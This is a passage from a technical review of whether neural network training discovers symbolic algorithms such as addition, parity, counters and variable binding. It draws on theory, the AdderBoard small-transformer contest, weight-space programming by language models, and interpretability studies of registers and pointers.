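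These results answer one form of the nativist argument. Training found an exact combination of bits without a built-in preference for small combinations, and the network was still learning while the error curve was flat. But the computation needed rises steeply with the number of pieces that must be in place before the error improves. If a register is useless until several other parts work, training faces the same kind of problem.

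Addition is easier than parity in this respect. In binary addition, the carry out of a column is 1 when at least two of its three inputs are 1, so it agrees with each input in three cases out of four. The two digits in a column are equal half the time, and then they determine the carry regardless of the columns to the right. A network that looks back only one or two columns will therefore get many digits right, and gradient descent can improve on that. The theorems about large hidden parities do not show that addition is unlearnable from input-output examples. But partial credit also rewards shortcuts that ignore long chains of carries.

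### A claimed proof that training finds symbols

Wang and Wang (2025), in *Why Neural Network Can Discover Symbolic Structures with Gradient-based Training*, make a broader claim than Barak and colleagues. Their main example is a two-layer network that learns to combine two elements of an abelian group, such as hours on a 12-hour clock, where 9 + 5 = 2. They replace the network's hidden units with a continuous distribution over infinitely many units, and the steps of gradient descent with a smooth flow.

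In this setting, the error depends on the weights only through the averages of certain products of weights. One kind of perfect solution sets each of these averages to 0 or 1. Wang and Wang prove that such solutions can be combined to make new ones, regardless of how the weights are trained. Their central theorem is that during training each average moves towards its target value independently of the others, provided that the weights start from a normal distribution, each product contains an odd number of factors (at least three), and rotating or reflecting the weights rotates or reflects the direction of training in the same way.

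Wang and Wang acknowledge that networks do not normally satisfy the symmetry assumption, and suggest enforcing it through the architecture. They also describe their results as an idealised foundation. Even if the theorem held as they intend, it would apply only to networks designed to have the right symmetry, which is a weaker result than the title suggests.

The assumptions also conflict. Reversing the sign of every weight is one of the reflections, so the symmetry assumption requires the direction of training to reverse too. But a product with an odd number of factors has the same slope after the reversal. For example, the slope of w³ is 3w², which is the same at w = 2 and w = −2. The updates would have to both reverse and stay the same, which is possible only if they are zero. As stated, the theorem therefore applies only when the network is not learning, so it gives no evidence that gradient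 descent finds symbolic structure.

### Intermediate answers and easier problems

Parity becomes easy to learn when the learner also receives the intermediate results. The parity of eight hidden bits can be computed in seven steps: four parities of two bits each, two parities of those results, and one final parity. Each step combines only two items, and a pair gives a clear gradient even among many irrelevant bits.

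Wies, Levine and Shashua (2022), in *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks*, proved that a simple recurrent network can learn to compute the parity of a randomly chosen half of its input bits from a polynomial number of examples and updates. During training, the network received the correct result of each earlier step, and at test time it had to use its own results. The error rate of the final answer is at most the sum of the error rates of the steps, so 100 steps with a 0.01% error rate each would make at most 1% of the final answers wrong.

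Kim and Suzuki proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer that writes out the intermediate parities. It can learn any parity in a single update if it is given the correct earlier results during training. If it has to build on its own earlier outputs, it still needs only a few updates, provided it uses extra data to check the steps. However, they fixed the feed-forward part of the transformer to compute the parity of two bits. With bits written as +1 and −1, this part turns the average of two bits into their product, so 0, the average of +1 and −1, becomes −1. Training only had to find which two items to combine at each step.

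In both cases, the training data specify which partial results the network should compute and in what order. For column addition, the data would give the carry that the network's register should hold at each column. The theorems therefore show that a network can learn to follow a procedure when trained on its steps, but not that it can discover the procedure from inputs and outputs alone.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues trained a network to look at a set of small images of lines and tell whether the number sloping one way was odd or even. Trained only on the final answers, the network succeeded with one or two images but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 updates. When training also supplied the slope of each line, the network learned the task within 2,500 updates for every number of images they tried.

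A teacher can also help without showing any steps. *Learning Compositional Functions with Transformers from Easy-to-Hard Data* (2025) studies chains of k operations on N items, where each operation acts on the result of the one before. Given only the final answers to these chains, any statistical-query learner with polynomial computing time needs a number of examples that grows as N to a power proportional to k. A transformer can learn the same task from a polynomial number of examples if it trains first on single operations, then on chains of two, then four, doubling the length each time. The training still uses only inputs and outputs, but the shorter chains let the learner learn from partial progress, which the long chains alone do not. Someone has to choose the sequence, though a school curriculum or a varied collection of text might supply easy and hard problems together.

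Wies and colleagues proved that a network can learn any function computable in polynomial time if it receives enough intermediate results. They contrasted this with tasks that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn from final answers alone. That second claim rests on unproved assumptions, either standard ones from cryptography or one from computational complexity theory.

The results on parity and on chains of operations need no assumption of this kind, including the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which says that the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. They follow from how little information an average or a gradient carries, which does not depend on how fast the learner can compute. Wies and colleagues' general claim assumes only that certain problems have no polynomial-time solution. An algorithm for 3-SAT that was faster than exponential but still not polynomial would not contradict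 that assumption.

### Gold's theorem

In all these results, the examples contain enough information, and the question is whether gradient descent can use it. E. Mark Gold's 1967 theorem concerns the information itself and applies to every learning algorithm. The learner receives input-output pairs one at a time, in any order that eventually includes every input, and names a program after each pair. It succeeds if, after finitely many wrong guesses, it settles on a program that computes the function correctly and never changes to a wrong one. As Papazov and Flammarion (2025) state the result in *Learning Algorithms in the Limit*, no algorithm can learn, in this sense, the whole class of functions that a program can compute for every input.

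No learning program can identify every computable function from input-output examples, because any finite list of examples fits many functions. If no further examples could make the learner change its guess after some list, it would be right about at most one of the functions that fit that list. A learner that succeeds on all of them must therefore change its guess after some continuation of every list. A program can find such a continuation by trying them one by one, add it to the list, and repeat. This produces a computable function on which the learner changes its guess forever, so it never settles on the right function.

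Any single function is still learnable under Gold's theorem. For example, a learner that always names the school method of addition learns addition immediately. Some very large classes are learnable too. Papazov and Flammarion proved that a learner can identify, from inputs and outputs alone, any function computable in polynomial time, including addition, multiplication and sorting. A rough upper limit on how long the unknown program may run on each input is enough to remove Gold's barrier.

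*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) uses Gold's theorem to argue for training on traces, which record what a procedure reads and writes and where it moves, but not its internal states. Traces make every computable function learnable in the limit, but inputs and outputs are already enough in principle for arithmetic, so this argument gives little reason to prefer traces there. The better reason is practical, since traces give gradient descent the intermediate results that made parity easy to learn.

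Learning in the limit also puts no bound on time or the number of examples. The known general method tries programs one after another, which takes exponential time. Traces do not remove this difficulty in the worst case, because Papazov and Flammarion proved that some functions computable in linear time have no reasonably small set of traces that identifies them. Gradient descent does not try programs one by one. Gold's theorem does not rule out success on addition, but finding out what an ordinary network learns from a given set of sums requires training one.

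## Whether training finds a program that is known to fit in the network

Hand-written weights show whether a network fails because of its design or its training. If the hand-written weights carry out a task that a trained network of the same design gets wrong, training did not find an algorithm that the network can represent.

People have written networks by hand since the 1940s, when Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts chose every connection in small networks that computed logical functions. Compilers can now set the weights instead. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues published in 2023, translates programs into transformer weights from RASP, a small language for describing what transformers compute. A compiled network proves that the program fits in the network. Finding out whether training would reach the same program requires training a comparable network, as many people have done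 for ten-digit addition.

### The AdderBoard contest

The researcher Dimitris Papailiopoulos asked two AI coding agents to train the smallest transformer that could add two ten-digit numbers. Claude Code produced one with 6,080 parameters (the numbers that training can adjust), and Codex produced one with 1,644. He then turned the task into a public contest called AdderBoard, which lists trained networks and networks with hand-written weights separately.

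An entry must get at least 99% of 10,000 random sums right. It needs at least one attention layer and must produce its answer one token at a time. The code around the network may not pair up digits or pass on a carry, and it should work unchanged for another task with different weights. Entrants may choose the format, for example by writing the digits with the units first. A number that the network uses in several places counts once, and fixed position codes do not count. Trained entries may use any learning method that would also work on other models and other data.

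In mid-April 2026, the smallest hand-written network on the lists had 10 parameters and the smallest trained one had 62. Both got every test sum right. *MicroAdder* (Zarechnev, 2026) reported an unlisted trained network with 57 parameters. In October, *Infinity Machine* (Ganesan, 2026) reported a 5-parameter design that an AI agent had worked out from the rules alone in eight minutes.

A network can meet the 99% pass mark without handling long carries. A carry passes through a column whose two digits add up to 9, which happens in one column out of ten. Only about 0.3% of random sums contain a carry that passes through three or more such columns in a row, so a network that got all of those sums wrong could still qualify. The contest's test script therefore adds ten extreme cases, including the longest possible carries. The 57-parameter and 5-parameter networks passed those as well.

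### Addition with five parameters

A network that adds column by column has to find the right digits, work out the carry and choose one of ten digits to write. Ganesan's network finds the digits with two attention heads and a position code that repeats every 11 positions. If each number has ten digits followed by one separator, the digits of one column are 11 positions apart, so they share a code.

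The network works out each carry from the answer digits it has already written, without storing the carry from one column to the next. In the sum worked through earlier, the units column contained 5 and 7 and the digit written was 2. Since 5 + 7 − 2 = 10, that column must have produced a carry. The fourth column contained 1 and 0 and the digit written was 2. Since 1 + 0 − 2 = −1, it produced none. The result is always 9 or 10 when a column produces a carry and 0 or −1 when it doesn't, so a single threshold can tell the two cases apart.

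Several of the smallest entries on Papailiopoulos's list build such a threshold from two ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into 0. If s is the total of a column, the expression

ReLU(s − 9) − ReLU(s − 10)

is 0 when s is 9 or less and 1 when s is 10 or more. To choose the digit to write, several entries give each digit d the score 2dx − d², where x is the number they have calculated. This score is highest for the digit closest to x. If x is 7, the digit 7 scores 49, while 6 and 8 both score 48. A vector of two numbers, d and d², can therefore represent all ten digits.

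*Building a Minimal Transformer for 10-digit Addition* describes a 36-parameter network that computes the whole sum as a single number instead of adding column by column. It uses a standard method of making attention weaken with distance, with the rate set so that the weight falls tenfold with each position. In 47 + 36, the digits 4 and 7 therefore contribute 40 and 7, and the sum appears as 83. To choose the first digit, the network compares 8.3 with 0.5, 1.5, 2.5 and so on, and writes 8 because 8.5 is closest. It then subtracts 80 before choosing the next digit. The sum must be accurate to at least 11 digits, so the network needs 64-bit arithmetic.

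None of these designs has the 200-entry digit table or carry register that a programmer would expect. The units add digits as quantities, and the written answer replaces the register. A researcher who looked inside a trained adder only for a table and a register could therefore miss a correct algorithm.

Gradient descent can fail to find a method even when the method is short to write down. The 36-parameter network's designer doubts that training could find the network, because its very large internal scores would make training unstable and hardly anyone trains in 64-bit arithmetic.

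### How the 57-parameter adder learned

Zarechnev's network has one layer, one attention head and a residual stream of five numbers, two for the digit and three for its position. Attention scores depend only on position, and the digits supply the content that attention collects. The ten digits are equally spaced along an arc of a circle, so three trained numbers describe them all: the radius, the starting angle and the spacing. The feed-forward part has two hidden units. With one, the network got only 60% of the individual digits right.

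All 57 parameters started from random values, and training took about five minutes on one graphics processor. In a typical run, the network first reaches 50% to 70% accuracy on individual digits while getting almost no complete sums right. After 20,000 to 40,000 steps, the share of correct sums jumps to over 90% within a few thousand steps, then fluctuates before settling at 100%. The 57-parameter version made its jump at step 44,000.

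Whether the jump happened depended on the training examples. In 9,999,999,999 + 1, the carry has to pass through every column. In random sums, the units column produces a carry 45% of the time, and each of the other nine columns has a one-in-ten chance of adding up to 9 and so passing the carry on. A full-length carry therefore occurs about once in two billion sums, and ordinary training would almost certainly never include one. The shortcut of looking back only one or two columns gets most digits right.

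Zarechnev filled the early training data with long carries and then phased them out. An earlier version with 75 parameters, with the share of such sums set to 0.3, succeeded from about one random starting point in ten. That version removed the long carries whenever digit accuracy passed 90%. Accuracy then dropped, the long carries came back, and the cycle repeated. With the share set to 0.8 and a fixed timetable for phasing them out, a 74-parameter version succeeded from all three starting points. Three runs are very few, and the experiment does not separate the effects of the share and the timetable because both changed together. The result still fits the previous section's theory that gradient descent learns a shortcut when the cases where it fails are rare.

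The format of the answer also helped. The network writes the units first, and training of this kind normally supplies the correct earlier digits while the network predicts the next one. As the arithmetic above shows, the carry can be worked out from those digits. The answer is therefore partly an execution trace, which makes the task easier than producing the whole sum at once. Zarechnev describes the trained carry mechanism as a circuit that looks ahead at the input digits but also, for the smallest version, as one that passes the carry along through the written answer. A causal intervention could show which description is correct.

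### How large the gap is

Zarechnev compares the trained network's 57 parameters with the 36 to 40 in hand-written networks and concludes that training needs 1.43 times as many parameters as the task requires. That figure uses an old record, and newer hand-written networks give much larger ratios.

| Hand-written network | Parameters | 57 divided by this number |
|---|---|---|
| Those in Zarechnev's comparison | 36 to 40 | 1.4 to 1.6 |
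| Smallest on the April 2026 list | 10 | 5.7 |
| Ganesan's, October 2026 | 5 | 11.4 |

Even these ratios are rough, because the number of parameters depends on the counting rules. The 36-parameter network has 95 non-zero numbers if its identity matrices are included. The code for *TinyAdder*, a hand-written network with 9 parameters, includes a note acknowledging that it pushes the rules. After Ganesan's agents had reached 5 parameters, they reported a network with only one in their next session. They had moved the other four weights into the program as constants, and a stricter count brought the total back to 5.

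The trained entries also contain a lot of design. Zarechnev, who names the AI model Claude as co-author, started from another contestant's 242-parameter network and reduced it to 57 parameters in twelve steps. At many of these steps he inspected the trained weights and built what he found into the next version. When one row of the attention weights had shrunk almost to zero, he removed it. When the learned position codes came close to a regular spiral, he fixed them to an exact spiral, so they no longer counted as parameters. He took another idea from a hand-written network with 40 parameters. He trained the final 57 parameters from scratch, but earlier training runs and human choices had already narrowed the search.

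The contest rewards small networks, which are hard to train by gradient descent. Papailiopoulos notes that several contestants saw accuracy change sharply at around 800 parameters, and Claude Code's original network with 6,080 learned to add perfectly without most of the later tricks. So a network can both represent and learn ten-digit addition. Training has difficulty finding the most compact version, but an engineer would care much less about that than about whether the network adds correctly.

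### A counter that the training objective does not prefer

In the adders, training has trouble reaching a solution that would meet its objective. In other cases, the correct solution does not score best on that objective. Nur Lan, Emmanuel Chemla and Roni Katzir demonstrated this in *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (2024) with the language a^n b^n, whose strings consist of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's, such as aabb. To predict when a string ends, a network needs a counter that goes up with each a and down with each b.

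Lan and colleagues built a recurrent network by hand that does this correctly. They found that it was not an optimum of the usual training objective, which measures how many bits it takes to encode the actual next symbols using the network's predictions. This remained true when they added the standard penalties on large weights or used other common methods to prevent overfitting.

Suppose, for example, that after each a, another a follows with probability 0.7 and the first b with probability 0.3, and that the longest string in the training data has twelve a's. The correct network assigns probability 0.3 to the b after the twelfth a, which gives a loss of log₂(1/0.3), or about 1.7 bits. A network that predicts b with certainty at that point has no loss there. The second network therefore scores better on the usual objective, although it is wrong about every string with thirteen a's.

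The alternative that Lan and colleagues tested is minimum description length, which adds the cost of writing down the network itself:

total cost = bits to describe the network + bits to encode the data using it

A special rule for the twelfth a now has to save more bits than it takes to describe, and a saving of 1.7 bits is not enough. With this objective, the correct counter was an optimum. The standard penalties do not have the same effect because they measure the size of a weight, not the information in it. They penalize a weight of 100 far more than one of 0.13724, though 100 takes fewer digits to write.

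This is a problem for the idea, described earlier, that ordinary training amounts to a search for short programs. For this language, at least, the shortest correct program scores worse on the usual objective than a network that fits accidents of the sample. Description length cannot simply replace that objective, because it changes in jumps, which leaves gradient descent no slope to follow. In *Minimum Description Length Recurrent Neural Networks* (2022), Lan, Chemla, Katzir and Michal Geyer searched with an evolutionary algorithm instead and found small networks that count correctly. The result supports both the connectionist claim that a general search can discover a counter from examples and the nativist claim that gradient descent on prediction error is the wrong search.

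### Parity and the shape of the landscape

The previous section explained why a hidden parity gives gradient descent almost no signal. Transformers also have difficulty learning the parity of a whole string, where every bit counts and the network doesn't have to find the relevant ones. Yet a transformer can compute it. In *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention* (2022), David Chiang and Peter Cholak wrote the weights of a two-layer transformer that does so for strings of any length.

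The transformer's first layer averages the bits to get the share of 1s. A feed-forward part uses this share to mark position k, where k is the number of 1s. In 10110, k is 3. The second layer checks whether the marked position is odd or even, using a position code that alternates between +1 and −1. The signal weakens as the string gets longer, so the design relies on the transformer's normalisation step to amplify it.

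Michael Hahn and Mark Rofin explained in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* (2024) why training tends to miss such solutions. Changing any bit reverses the parity, but in a string of 100 bits it moves the average by only 0.01, so the network must turn tiny differences into opposite answers. A small change to weights that do this ruins the result. Hahn and Rofin proved that the low point in the error landscape becomes steeper as the strings get longer, and they found the same trend in transformers they trained. Gradient descent takes steps of a certain size, so it is unlikely to land or stay in a very narrow pit. Writing out intermediate results removes this difficulty too.

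### Multiplication and a missing long-range link

The difficulty also affects ordinary arithmetic. In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025), Xiaoyan Bai, Itamar Pres, Yuntian Deng and colleagues trained small transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers. When the training data contained only questions and answers, the networks got fewer than 1% of the products completely right, and a larger network did no better.

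A network of the same size reached 100% accuracy when the researchers first trained it on written-out intermediate steps, then gradually removed those steps until it gave the answer directly. This shows that weights that solve the task exist for that design, and that gradient descent can find them with a different training procedure.

The ordinary networks learned the digits at the ends of the product but not those in the middle. In 47 × 36, for example, the last digit depends only on 7 × 6 = 42, which gives a 2 and a carry of 4. The next digit depends on 4 × 6 + 7 × 3 + 4 = 49, which gives a 9 and another carry of 4. With four-digit numbers, a middle column is the sum of as many as four such products, plus a carry that depends on all the columns before it. As with a hidden parity, learning one of these steps doesn't reduce the training loss until the network has learned the others.

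Bai and colleagues tested this explanation by adding a second training target. As the network predicted each digit, it also had to produce the running total for that column, such as 42 and 49 in the example. The same small transformer then learned to multiply with 99% accuracy. The second target specified which quantity to compute, but the network still did not have to write out any steps. Someone who knew the algorithm had to choose that quantity, so the experiment supports the nativists about training on final answers alone, although the network needed little extra help.

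### Language models that write weights

Since late 2026, language models have made hand-written networks much easier to produce. In *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*, Takehi, Teoh and colleagues (2026) coined the term weight-space programming for having a language model read, edit or write another network's weights by reasoning about them, without training. In one experiment, they asked OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra to write, in a single reply and without tools, networks that play miniature versions of Atari games.

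In the bat-and-ball game Breakout, the written network scored 517 points, against 25 for a network of the same design trained for 500 million steps. According to the review by Maier (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming*, the trained network scored higher in the other two games, by 89 to 53 in Seaquest and 55 to 53 in Asterix. The Breakout comparison probably understates how well training can do. *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming* (Goworek, Hickey and colleagues, 2026) cites another study in which well-tuned training reached 679, though the two set-ups may differ.

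Goworek and colleagues repeated the Breakout experiment and obtained scores of 514, 550 and 307. They also examined the original network. Only 815 of its 20,486 weights were nonzero, whereas a network trained on the same game used nearly all its weights. Many of the nonzero weights were in the hundreds, so the original network's units acted like switches. Two units track the direction of the ball, four predict the column where it will land, and the next layer moves the bat there. Two language models, working separately, translated the weights back into Python code, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game states tested.

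Writing weights directly works less well when nobody knows a program for the task. The networks Astra wrote to recognise handwritten digits averaged 50% accuracy, while training the same design gives 97%. Comparing each image with the average image of each digit gives 82%. Training therefore finds weights for this task that the writer cannot, the reverse of what happens with parity.

In *Interpretable weight-space programming builds transparent transformers and brain encoding models*, Mehta, Singh and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 write the weights of transformers for 13 tasks with known algorithms, including multiplication, sorting and finding the greatest common divisor. Claude could not train the networks, but after each attempt it saw its score on 200 examples and could revise the weights. All 26 runs reached 100% on 2,000 hidden examples. The smallest perfect networks had a median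 of 166 parameters.

Most of these networks carry out textbook methods. To find the greatest common divisor of A and B, one repeatedly replaces the pair with |A − B| and the smaller of the two numbers. Starting from 12 and 18, this gives 6 and 12, then 6 and 6, then 0 and 6, so the answer is 6. The written network does each replacement with three ReLU units and repeats the block 1,000 times. The multiplication network adds shifted partial products, as in long multiplication. The designs were unconstrained and differed from those of Bai and colleagues, so the two multiplication results are not directly comparable. Together, though, they make it hard to attribute training's failures to the transformer architecture.

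Writers free to choose any design tend to choose lookup tables. In *Weight-Space Programming Doesn't Need Transformers*, Ok and Lee (2026) asked three language models to build networks that answer multiple-choice science questions. All three wrote facts as short sentences, such as one about hollow bones helping birds to fly, and turned each sentence into a row of a sparse table that a fixed procedure searches. The best network scored 54%, compared with about 25% for guessing. Small networks trained from scratch reached at most 33%, while language models pretrained on large amounts of text reached up to 82%. The writers chose tables because they could trace a wrong answer to one row and correct it, and deleting a row changed only about one other answer. This is close to the nativists' engineering argument, but gradient descent gains nothing from being able to repair one row at a time, because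 it adjusts every weight at once.

### Training the written designs

*Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents* (Lehmann, 2026) made the most direct comparison between writing and training. The paper used 20 unpublished families of puzzle games, so the language models could not have seen solutions. The writers received the source code of each game but not the levels used for testing.

In one part of the study, every network had the same design, with 57,289 parameters. GPT-6 Astra, the best writer, produced networks that solved 56% of the test episodes after some rounds of feedback. Networks trained on the levels shown to the writers solved at most 11%. Lehmann stresses that this comparison is unequal, because the source code specifies the rules and a handful of levels does not. Networks of the same design solved 90% of the episodes when their training data included the test levels,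 so the design was large enough and gradient descent could train it.

In another part of the study, the writers designed their own networks. Astra's networks solved 89% of the episodes with the weights it had written, but only 1% after Lehmann reset those weights to random values and trained the same designs. Many of the networks had a gradient of zero at the start of training because they were full of hard switches, and others became unstable. The training budget was limited, so this does not prove that the networks can't be trained. Lehmann cites a similar, older case, in which a very small network can run the Game of Life (a grid of cells that switch on and off by a fixed rule) exactly, but networks of that size rarely learn it.

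Lehmann tested whether training could improve 18 networks that each started from a written solution. The training used PPO, a standard reinforcement learning method that takes gradient steps to make rewarded actions more likely. Success across the networks fell from 51% before training to 4% at the first checkpoint.

| Change to the written weights | Success afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 51% |
| Random noise, one ten-millionth of typical weight size | 31% |
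| Random noise, one ten-thousandth of typical weight size | 5% |
| First PPO checkpoint | 4% |
| Random change as large as the PPO change | 6% |

A step the size of a PPO update was enough to break the written weights. A random change did almost as much damage, which suggests that training was not leading the network towards a better solution. Hahn and Rofin describe a similar situation for parity, where a correct solution occupies a region so small that gradient descent steps over it. Smaller steps did less harm, and with the gentlest method tested, the success rate ended at 22% to 25%. When asked to, two writers produced weights that withstood about 10,000 times more noise, but PPO's first update on those networks was 10 to 100 times larger and still destroyed most of their success.

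These failures are specific to the way the programs were written. Exact zeros and hard switches make a network easy to understand but hard to train. A network with smooth units and redundant parts could perhaps do the same computation and tolerate small changes. The results therefore rule out the simple plan of writing the symbolic parts by hand and leaving the rest to ordinary training, but they leave open whether training can find a smoother, more redundant version of the same algorithm. Language models also cannot yet reliably add symbolic parts to large networks that already work. In *WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026), Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.83 out of 1 for writing small networks from scratch but only 0.40 for repairing existing ones.

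Astra and Claude, which wrote the weights, are themselves networks trained by gradient descent, and this complicates the comparison between design and training. Training has thus produced systems that can write a counter, a table or Euclid's algorithm into another network's weights, though they did not have to discover these from inputs and outputs. Mehta and colleagues found that the model mostly used known algorithms, which people had described in the text it learned from. Goworek and colleagues found that models could write a good game strategy as Python code about a generation before they could write it as weights. The ability to write weights seems to have grown out of programming, which people invented and wrote down in explicit symbols.

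## Whether trained networks contain registers, memories and lookup tables

To learn which parts training builds, researchers have to examine the inside of a trained network. Their main tool is a causal intervention, in which they run the network on two inputs, copy some of the internal activity from one run into the other, and check whether the answer changes as their hypothesis predicts. For example, if a network that adds numbers stores the carry in a certain place, copying a carry of 1 into that place during a sum that has no carry there should raise the next digit by one.

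### Following a variable through a program

In *How Do Transformers Learn Variable Binding in Symbolic Programs?*, Wu, Geiger and Millière (2025) applied this tool to a small transformer they had trained to run programs. Each program had 16 lines that set a letter equal to a digit or to another letter, and a last line that asked for the value of one letter. If a program contains b = 8, q = b and z = q, finding that z is 8 takes three steps. The programs needed up to four steps, and the lines not needed for the answer were distractors. The transformer was trained on 450,000 programs with their answers but without the intermediate steps, so this was close to input-output training.

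| Training steps | Accuracy | What the network did |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 800 | about 12% | Answered with a digit, more or less at random |
| 1,200 to 14,000 | 56% | Mostly gave the digit on the first or second line |
| 34,000 to 105,400 | over 99.9% by the end | Followed the chain of letters |

Six runs from different random starting points went through the same phases. The shortcut in the middle phase helped because long chains tend to begin near the top of the program. Wu and colleagues had already changed how they generated programs, because networks trained on simpler programs relied on shortcuts alone. They did not show the network how to follow a chain, but they did choose training data on which following it improved the network's predictions.

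To see how the trained network finds an answer, the researchers changed only the digit at the start of the chain, for example to b = 3. They then copied activity from the changed run into the original run, one position and one layer at a time. If a copy switched the answer to 3, the network was carrying the value at that position and layer. In the early layers, the value was still at the digit. Between layers 6 and 9 it moved along the chain, first to the b in q = b and then to the q in z = q. By layer 10 it was at the z in the question, and the final layers passed it to the position where the network gives its answer. A few attention heads accounted for most of this movement. One of them handled both the second and the third step, which suggests that the network reuses one operation instead of having a separate circuit for each step.

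Training made the right-hand side of each line work much like an addressable memory cell. Its vector in the residual stream contains the digit in one set of directions and the name of the variable that the line defines in another. Wu and colleagues identified 10 directions for digits and 26 for names. Swapping only the digit directions between two programs changed the answer as predicted in 92% of cases, and swapping only the name directions did so in 87%. The name serves as the address, because a later line that mentions it can find the cell by matching.

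The finished network still uses the old shortcut when the answer is on the first line, sending that digit almost straight to the output, and it follows the chain only when the shortcut would fail. Wu and colleagues also tried to read the values of all the variables from the vector at the end of each line, and recovered the complete set only 9% of the time. They conclude that the network tracks only what it needs. This result is weak evidence against an addressable store, because no single cell of a computer's memory holds the whole memory either. A bigger gap in the evidence is that their sample programs never give a variable a second value, and a register has to be able to replace one value with another.

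### Pointers and addresses in language models

Similar mechanisms appear in large models trained on ordinary text. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, gave Llama-3-70B short stories in which, for instance, Bob fills a bottle with beer and Carla then fills a cup with coffee. They asked the model what one character believed about a container.

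The model labels each character, object and drink as first or second in order of mention. At the word "coffee" it stores an address, made up of the labels for Carla and the cup, along with the label "second drink". When the question mentions Carla and the cup, the model copies their labels to the end of the text, where they act as a pointer. Attention matches the pointer to the address and retrieves "second drink". The model then uses that label in the same way to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these operations a lookback.

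Their best test used a second story in which Carla comes first and fills the cup with tea. They copied the model's activity at the last position of this story into the original story. When they did this after layer 56, the model answered "tea", because it had already fetched the word by then. Between layers 34 and 52, the copied activity made the model answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. This result makes sense only if those layers hold a pointer to the first drink, which is beer in the original story. The pointer gives only a location, so it is the kind of address that Gallistel finds missing from neural network models of the brain.

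These stories had only two characters and two drinks. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) found that addresses based on order become less precise in longer lists. With 20 groups of three items, order almost fully determined the answer at the beginning and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of the model's behaviour in the middle, where the model often gave a neighbouring item instead.

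Models make up for this with two other mechanisms, and Gur-Arieh and colleagues designed an experiment that distinguishes all three. In the original text, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Tim. In the second text, Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is about Ann. If the researchers copy activity from the second text into the first and that activity means "second pair", the model will answer jam. If it means "whatever goes with Ann", the answer will be ale, and if it points directly to the word "pie", the answer will be pie. All three effects occurred in nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. A formula that combined the three had 95% agreement with the models' answer probabilities. Retrieval by name is content-addressable, so these models combine the two kinds of memory that Gallistel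 contrasts. Retrieval by position, the part that resembles a computer's memory, is reliable only for short lists or near the ends of long ones.

### Replacing a stored value

*Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (Tang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested overwriting with texts about seven boxes. The sentences describe objects being put into the boxes, removed or moved, and the model must then say what one box contains. A programmer would give each box a record and update it after every sentence.

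When asked what was in a box, CodeLlama-13B gathered the relevant sentences all at once rather than replaying the changes in order. Tang and colleagues trained simple classifiers, called probes, to read the objects' locations from the model's activity just before it answered. The probes could tell whether an object was in the box asked about roughly 90% of the time, but they located objects among all the boxes less than 30% of the time. If the model had replayed the changes in order, the box's earlier contents would have shown up in earlier layers, but they did not.

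Removal worked in an especially crude way. The model marked the removed object as something not to mention, and the mark that affected its answers was not tied to any box. In the standard test each object is in only one box, so the crude method gives the right answer. Tang and colleagues worked out where it should go wrong and then measured how often the model wrongly left the object out:

| Situation | CodeLlama-13B | Llama-3.1-70B |
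|---|---|---|
| The text removes an object from a box it was never in | 84% | 49% |
| Two boxes hold the same kind of object and one loses it | 56% | 27% |
| The text removes an object and later puts it in another box | 62% | 1% |

In the first two situations, erasing the mark brought the object back in 59% to 74% of the failures. The larger model hardly ever made the third mistake, so scale seems to help. Both models date from 2023 or 2024 and had to answer without writing out any steps. Newer ones may do better. But the study shows that a model can score well on a memory test without having anything like a register.

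### Roles that any token can fill

The ABA and ABB patterns from the infant experiments test whether a network has a variable in the stricter sense of a role that any item can fill. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two complete examples of one pattern, made of random tokens, and a third example without its last token. The model predicted the missing token correctly 95% of the time.

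Three groups of attention heads do this in sequence. The first group compares the tokens within each example and gives the last token a role, A or B, according to which earlier token it matches. The second group uses mainly these roles to predict which role comes next. The third retrieves the token with that role in the unfinished example.

To separate roles from tokens, Yang and colleagues used pairs of prompts like "lamp stone lamp" and "stone lamp lamp". Both end in "lamp", which is A in the first prompt and B in the second. Copying the first group's activity at that last token from one prompt to the other pushed the model towards the answer for the other pattern. Disabling the most important heads in any of the three groups soon reduced the probability of the right answer to zero. Disabling unimportant heads in the same layers had that effect only when almost all of them were disabled.

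This is close to what Marcus proposed for infants, a set of registers and a rule that compares their contents. Training produced it without anyone designing it in. The roles still carried some trace of the particular tokens, so the variables were not perfectly abstract.

### Spare patches as storage

Image transformers divide a picture into small squares, called patches, and keep a vector for each. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) reports that in DINOv2, an image model from Meta, about 2% of these vectors were roughly ten times longer than the rest. Most belonged to patches of plain background that looked like their neighbours. Probes identified a patch's position in the image from its long vector only 23% of the time, against 42% for ordinary vectors. But from a single long vector, a probe could identify the type of aircraft in a photograph 79% of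 the time, against 17% for an ordinary one. The network appears to have discarded what little information the patch held and used the space to store information about the whole picture. The long vectors appeared only in the three largest of six model sizes, and only after a third of the training.

Darcet and colleagues then trained models with a few extra tokens that correspond to no part of the image, which they named registers, and the long vectors disappeared from the patches. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) reports that editing the neurons that create the long vectors moves the storage to other patches or to an added token.

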